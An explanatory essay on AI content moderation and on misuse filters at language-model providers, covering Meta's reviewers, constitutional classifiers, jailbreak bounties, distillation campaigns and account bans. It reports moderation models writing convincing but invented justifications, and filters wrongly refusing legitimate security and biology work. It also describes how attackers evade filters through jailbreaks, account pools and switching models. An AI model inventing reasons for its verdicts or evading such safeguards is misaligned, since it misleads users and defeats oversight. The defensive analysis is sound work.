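Facebook had so few reviewers that it could not always offer appeals. This reduced the number of posts it restored, whether or not it was making more mistakes, so appeals do not help in judging accuracy here.

Neither company's figures isolate the effect of staffing. People in lockdown posted different things and spent more time online, and reviewers were already leaving the offices before the first quarter ended. But the doubled success rate at YouTube and the fall and recovery at Instagram are hard to explain without the reduction in reviewers. With fewer reviewers, more violations stayed up on Instagram, while YouTube made more wrongful removals because it had set its program to act on uncertain cases.

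### Training a language model to review

By 2025 platforms could use language models as an alternative to paid reviewers, an option they lacked in 2020. A language model can read the rules, look at a post and the account that posted it, and give a verdict with reasons. It can work through a queue at any hour without fatigue.

Automated moderation still needs people to define the right answers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta obtains expert labels. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples. Their teams then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Many labels go through several rounds of correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost at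 least tenfold.

The researchers at Meta therefore looked for a training method that needs fewer labels. The usual one, supervised fine-tuning, shows a model many examples with the correct answers. They used reinforcement learning instead. For each post the model writes a group of different answers, each with its reasoning and a verdict. A program gives every answer a reward R, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a high value of

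(R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

They tested this on three unnamed moderation tasks with data from Meta's products. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models fine-tuned on tens of thousands. In one test, training on 61 examples worked as well as training on the full set of 677. The untrained model had given different verdicts on each of the 61 when asked several times. Examples that it always got wrong did not help, perhaps because they gave it no correct answers to learn from.

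Here the doubtful cases were the useful ones, unlike in the malware experiment. Miller and colleagues needed reviewers to fix wrong labels, while Liu and colleagues already had a label for every example and wanted to know which examples to train on.

When the model was rewarded only for the right verdict, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had almost no content. Starting with supervised fine-tuning kept the explanations well formed, but the model then wrote plausible arguments for the expected verdict that did not follow from the post or the policy. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding format, length and the quality of the reasoning. Another language model or a person judged the reasoning against a checklist. For platforms that must tell users why they removed a post, a convincing but invented reason may be worse than a short one, because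 the user will appeal against the wrong point.

The reported accuracy depends heavily on the training set-up. On one task, the extra rewards raised a model's detection rate from 58 to 71 per cent and its precision from 43 to 54 per cent, so nearly half of its flags were still wrong. On the same task, using more examples in each training step raised the detection rate at 90 per cent precision from 18 to 85 per cent. Liu and colleagues say their approach can surpass average human performance and come close to that of experts, but they give no scores for human reviewers.

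They also asked a model the same question many times and took the majority answer, much like a vote among reviewers. Before reinforcement learning, a single answer was right 72 per cent of the time and a majority of 32 answers 77 per cent. Afterwards, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. The trained model was more accurate, but voting hardly improved it because it mostly repeated the same mistakes. Weaknesses vary from one human reviewer to another, whereas an attacker who finds a post that one copy of the model approves can expect nearly every other copy to approve it too.

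### Replacing reviewers in 2025 and 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules over the next few years, and said they would find scams and other severe violations more accurately. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was already doing half of the company's content review in June. Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90 per cent of the review workload for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This figure refers to workload, so it does not mean that nine in ten reviewers would lose their jobs.

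In August, Meta said that wrong review decisions had fallen by more than 60 per cent and complaints about fake celebrity accounts by up to 80 per cent, according to the Indian newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026). In November, it said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing the rules and found 10 per cent more violations.

The 60 per cent figure is a change over time and the 13 per cent figure is a comparison with people, so the two need not conflict. Neither is an error rate. If human reviewers are wrong in 10 per cent of cases, 13 per cent fewer mistakes would mean an error rate of 8.7 per cent.

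Accuracy can also improve on average while declining for some users. Suppose four-fifths of cases are in languages that the model handles well, and it makes 25 per cent fewer mistakes than people in those cases. If people are equally accurate in every language, the model could make 35 per cent more mistakes than people in the remaining fifth and still make 13 per cent fewer overall.

Meta employees told the Guardian that the company's AI moderation systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that break no rule, as Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They also said that it had become harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake. Some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian text that Heer (2026) quotes in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. Insiders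 were also concerned about political effects, as the headline *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) indicates. Meta denies that political affiliation affects enforcement and points out that users can appeal.

The staff accounts are anecdotal, and people whose colleagues have lost their jobs have reasons to object. But the accounts concern unusual cases that would not show up in Meta's averages, so the staff's and Meta's descriptions could both be accurate.

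TikTok made a similar change earlier, in August 2025, when it put several hundred trust and safety jobs in Britain at risk. It said that automated systems already accounted for more than 85 per cent of its removals. That figure measures how much of the work is automated, and it would rise if the systems removed more harmless videos. The Communication Workers Union called the AI alternatives immature. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, later complained that TikTok had provided no credible data showing that the cuts would improve moderation.

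Protecting reviewers' mental health is a strong argument for automation, even if a model is no more accurate than they are. Reviewers spend their days looking at violence and abuse, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. A model can spare reviewers this harm by removing the worst material before anyone sees it.

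Appeals are less suited to automation. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users can often appeal only through more AI. A second model trained on the same data as the first is likely to confirm its mistakes, much as 32 answers from one model were hardly better than one. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints.

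These systems are also trained on human decisions. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini for moderation, then switched to its own model, trained on the decisions of human moderators, of whom the company has fewer and fewer. The model cannot learn from old decisions how to judge a scam that appeared last week. A few hundred new labels might be enough to teach it, if Liu and colleagues' results hold up in daily use, but training the experts who supply them takes a couple of months. A platform that dismisses those experts when its model performs well may have nobody ready to label the next attack.

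## Misuse filters on language model services

Companies that sell access to language models also have to classify what users send them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both screen for requests whose answers could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An attacker who gets a request past the filter gains nothing unless the model then writes something useful, so the provider can screen the model's answers as well as the requests. A social network can't add this second check because it doesn't write the posts.

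### Who sends the requests

Most requests come from ordinary users, including security engineers and virologists whose honest questions can look like attacks. Some come from researchers whom the company pays to test the filter. These researchers count as attackers too, but they tell the company which attacks worked, so the company gets labels that it seldom has for real attacks.

Other attackers work through thousands of accounts. Many of them want to distil the model, which means collecting its answers in order to train a rival model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies of doing this without permission. Its figures for four of them show how differently they spread the work:

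| Company | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million on the busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | About 6 |

A limit of 100 exchanges a day would have hampered the first two. Moonshot's accounts were, on average, no busier than an ordinary office worker's, so Anthropic could find them only by looking for connections between accounts.

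According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Because ordinary users wrote the questions, a filter that read only the text would have found little wrong, even though an attacker controlled the accounts.

An automated agent reads web pages, files and search results while it works, and Anthropic's filters check all of that material as well as the user's own messages. Text that somebody else wrote can therefore trigger a block for the user.

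### No audience and little human reading

Usually no one but the user reads a private exchange with a language model, so no one else can report it, and an attacker who gets a forbidden answer will not report it.

Victims of misuse may not know that a model is involved. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. Over two weeks, the personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans and so had no reason to contact Anthropic. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, which is allowed, so only someone who knew how the apps made money could see the fraud.

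Privacy also limits how much the provider can read. Some business customers have had agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their exchanges. One platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude used such an arrangement to hide its content. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required all customers of its most capable models to let it store their exchanges for 30 days. It says it does not train on this data and logs each time a person looks at it.

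### Training a filter on written rules

With few reports and few human labels, a provider needs another source of training examples. It can have a language model write them. Anthropic's researchers explained how in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025):

1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain language of the kinds of content that the filter should block or allow. For example, it might allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas.
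2. A language model writes many requests and answers of each kind.
3. The researchers vary these examples automatically, for instance by translating them, and add a large pool of harmless material to keep false positives down.
4. Two classifiers learn from the results. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

When the rules change, the company can use a language model to generate new examples without waiting for reviewers. At Meta, by comparison, going from a few hundred expert labels to a few thousand took months. But the generated examples may differ from what real attackers write.

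Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. If each missed a tenth of attacks independently, only 1 per cent would get past both. The true figure will be higher, because attackers look for requests that both miss. Using two classifiers also increases the number of harmless requests blocked: if each wrongly blocks 0.2 per cent, together they can block almost 0.4 per cent.

Anthropic tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user treat the model as if it had no safeguards. This is the most valuable form of the reusable mistake in the test set attack, because one discovery works for many different questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them got full answers to all ten forbidden questions with one method. But this version refused too many harmless requests and cost too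 much to run.

A more practical version blocked 95.6 per cent of 10,000 machine-written attacks, while the same model without the classifiers blocked 14 per cent. Adding the classifiers made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of real requests and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack this version for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, at least one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Participants in the two tests spent similar amounts of time, so the stricter version was probably more secure, but Anthropic was unwilling to impose its drawbacks on users.

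### Making the filter cheaper

Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. Their main classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer may look harmless by itself. Running it on everything would be expensive, so a cheap classifier checks all the traffic first and passes on only what looks suspicious. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂ and a share q of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost is

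c₁ + q · c₂

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 50 and q = 2 per cent, the average is 2 instead of 50. A false alarm at the first stage uses only some computing time, so the designer can make that stage very sensitive. The first stage must be sensitive because the second stage doesn't check anything that the first one lets through.

They used linear probes to reduce the computation needed for screening even further. A probe is a weighted sum of some of the numbers a language model computes as it reads and writes. Since the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation.

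The complete system used a fortieth of the computation needed to run the main classifier on all the traffic, and it refused 0.05 per cent of real requests. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the non-profit FAR.AI tested versions of the system.

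The lower refusal rate matters a great deal when attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attack and that the filter stops 95 per cent of attacks. If it wrongly refuses 0.38 per cent of harmless requests, about 2.4 per cent of its refusals are correct. If it wrongly refuses only 0.05 per cent, about 16 per cent are correct. Even with the better filter, a provider that banned users after a single refusal would mostly ban people who meant no harm.

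### Learning from a few observed attacks

Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that some attacks will always get through and asked how well a provider can recover after seeing only a few. In their approach, a language model writes many variants of each observed attack, and the provider uses the variants to update its defence. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of doing this, and retraining the classifier that screens requests worked best.

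Given one example of each attack strategy, this method cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, so a strategy that had worked 24 per cent of the time would then work about once in a thousand tries. It cut the success rate of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

The method resembles hash matching, except that one human judgement covers all the variants a language model generates, so the result depends heavily on how good that model is and how many variants it generates. A mistaken label would also spread to the variants. If an investigator mistook a toxicologist's unusual question for an attack, the filter would learn to refuse many similar questions.

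The other condition is speed, as in the theory of who adapts to whom, and retraining can't begin until somebody notices the first successful attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, traces a campaign back to the first week of July, nearly three months earlier. The company doesn't say that the campaign went unnoticed for all of that time. The average phishing campaign that Oest and colleagues studied was over within a day.

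Anthropic adopted a version of rapid response in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4. It said it could generate artificial attacks resembling those it had discovered and train a new classifier on them. Attackers have since automated their own work. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether antivirus products recognised its malware, and rebuilt the malware when they did. Attackers could test misuse filters in the same way. Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around a new detection faster than defenders can develop one.

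In its own tests, OpenAI measured how often attackers could extract a model's reasoning, the working notes it writes before an answer. The average success rate fell from 54.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). The attackers were six AI models, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). The tests covered only those six, and professional attackers who see the new defence before planning their next attempt may succeed more often.

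OpenAI also shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. In an experiment that 新智元 describes, OpenAI trained copies of one model on either the original reasoning or the summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the original reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Showing only summaries therefore reduces what an attacker gains from each exchange, even when no classifier recognises the exchange as part of an attack.

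### Account bans and human investigators

Filters judge a request in a fraction of a second. Both companies also employ investigators who look at whole accounts over days or weeks. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigators get leads from detection programs, the enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. The investigators work out what the person was doing, ban the accounts and pass on what they learned to the people who train the classifiers.

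A blocked request can still be a useful lead. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The work was to take place at a military institute, so investigators looked further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One wrote comments blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Investigators found part of their evidence outside OpenAI's service, by matching text and pictures that ChatGPT had produced to posts on X. They learned more from internal work reports that the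 operators had asked ChatGPT to edit, which described how to build believable accounts and avoid detection. Most of the posts attracted little or no response.

In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators also started from the tactics a user had described to ChatGPT and searched public sources for online activity that fitted them.

These reports are a poor guide to how much misuse there is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones and are not typical. In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose them because it had enough detail to study the attackers' techniques, so accounts it closed quickly would be less likely to appear. According to 新智元, OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation alone.

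Anthropic came closer to a systematic count when it searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Although Anthropic had picked out these users for suspicion, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm.

Investigators can also be wrong about who is behind an account. OpenAI linked part of the summer's distillation campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence. In the June report, OpenAI says it could not establish exactly which institution the second group worked for. In a case involving scam centres in Southeast Asia, some chats mentioned detention and attempts to escape, but OpenAI could not tell from them what any one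 person's circumstances were. A banned account may therefore have belonged to someone criminals were forcing to work.

### What the companies cannot see

A user whose account is banned can open another. The operator of the covert research platform returned within days of losing its accounts, and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready and moved its traffic there when the first pool of nearly 5,000 was closed.

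Other attackers switch to a different model. The research platform sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The defence succeeded for Fable 5, since the share of attacks on that model fell, but much of the attack continued elsewhere.

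Anthropic knew about these moves only because the people involved were still using Claude for part of their work. To Anthropic, a group that left completely would look the same as one that had given up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the operations the company disrupts use several models. A Russian operation, for instance, had ChatGPT write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity seldom stays on one platform.

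Downloadable models leave even less evidence, because they run on the attacker's own computers, where no provider can see the requests or close an account. OpenAI says that China's covert online operations emphasise downloadable Chinese models. It could not say why the two groups in its June report had used ChatGPT instead.

A filter on a language model cannot catch the parts of an influence operation that involve no AI. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts connected with a Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, much of what the centre published seems to have been original research by local employees who did not know whom they were working for.

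### Sending requests to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it added an option between answering a request and refusing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), if the classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after the launch, following a US export control directive, and later brought it back.

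A milder response allows a stricter filter. Let p be the probability that a request is an attack, H the harm that the filter prevents by stopping one, and F the cost of stopping a harmless request. Stopping a request is worthwhile if

p > F / (F + H)

If H is 99 times F, the provider should act whenever p is above 1 per cent. If a decent answer from a weaker model cuts F to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 0.1 per cent. The gain is smaller if the weaker model can also help the attacker, since H then shrinks too. One researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals used two of Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, and Anthropic thinks they provided mostly clerical help. But fallback models improve every year, and by autumn 2026 flagged biology questions were going to Claude Opus 5.

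Anthropic set the filter cautiously and admitted that it would catch harmless requests. In early data, it intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A paid public test of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. The public test result is encouraging but leaves considerable risk. If successes come at random, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours. A hundred attackers as skilled as the testers, working for 40 hours each, might then find a dozen. Anthropic aims to make each jailbreak slow and difficult enough to find that it can detect the method before anyone uses it on a large scale, but it does not expect to prevent them all.

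Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that users pay for some requests even when the filter stops them before the model has written anything. The charge applies to biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, and Anthropic says it is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Attackers lose money on these failed attempts, much as they lose an account when they are banned. Anthropic charges only in the categories where it has the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity is not among them, which suggests that honest security engineers face more mistaken blocks.

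### The cost to legitimate users

An average of under 5 per cent is compatible with a much higher rate for people whose jobs involve the filtered subjects. If 4 per cent of sessions belonged to security and biology professionals, and the filter intervened in 80 per cent of those sessions and 1 per cent of all others, the overall rate would be 4.2 per cent. The help page tells users to expect high rates of switching even for routine security work, and advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

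Security researchers object that the filters mistake defensive work for attacks. To find and repair a weakness, a defender often has to take the same first steps as an intruder. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 describes one case in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). OpenAI banned a researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after some reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works). Eleven days later it restored the account, apologised and said it had never prohibited reverse engineering.

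That article appeared in November, during a wave of complaints about closed ChatGPT accounts. Many came from people who had resold or shared access, but some said they had used the service only for themselves. Several said they had received no explanation. OpenAI had not commented at the time, so outsiders could not tell how many of the bans were mistakes. If a company closes 10,000 accounts a week and 1 per cent of those closures are mistakes, 100 innocent people lose access to their accounts and saved work each week. OpenAI also closes whole networks of connected accounts at once. This stops attackers from switching to a spare, but many people can lose their accounts because of one wrong connection.

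Better classifiers will solve only part of the problem. Two people can send the same question about a toxin, one to develop a painkiller and the other to poison somebody. If 99 of every 100 people who ask are honest, a filter that reads only the question cannot block the one dishonest person without also refusing the other 99. Anthropic's investigators reached this conclusion after two cases involving venoms and toxins, writing that in such areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm".

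Providers check the person as well as the request. Anthropic gives selected security organisations access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the filters removed, and it planned similar access for biologists. Security professionals can also apply for verification to use the Opus models with fewer blocks. Such programmes suit large institutions best. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them may find it harder to qualify, and attackers gain a reason to steal or invent professional identities, as they already do with ordinary accounts.

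### The release pause of November 2026

Anthropic has taken the more drastic measure of pausing the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The pause concerns what strangers can do with a finished model. The essay also disclosed a separate delay in training, which Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

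Delaying a model's public release helps the defender because the test set attack needs many attempts, and the public cannot make any until it has access. Meanwhile, Anthropic can fix the mistakes its testers find before anyone exploits them. It can also reduce false refusals, which matter more with each generation as the filtered model becomes more useful to honest specialists.

A filter tried only on testers and artificial examples has not been tried against the attackers who will arrive on the first day. Anthropic began storing 30 days of real traffic partly to learn about new attacks. The company therefore has to decide when the filter is good enough to release without the most useful data for judging it. A gradual release to larger and larger groups would supply some of that data at lower risk.

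The pause also binds only Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's essay sets out both the company's voluntary steps and principles for legislation, which include requirements for risk assessment, testing and outside audits. Without common rules, an attacker who cannot get Anthropic's newest model can look for a capable one with weaker safeguards, as Zhipu did.
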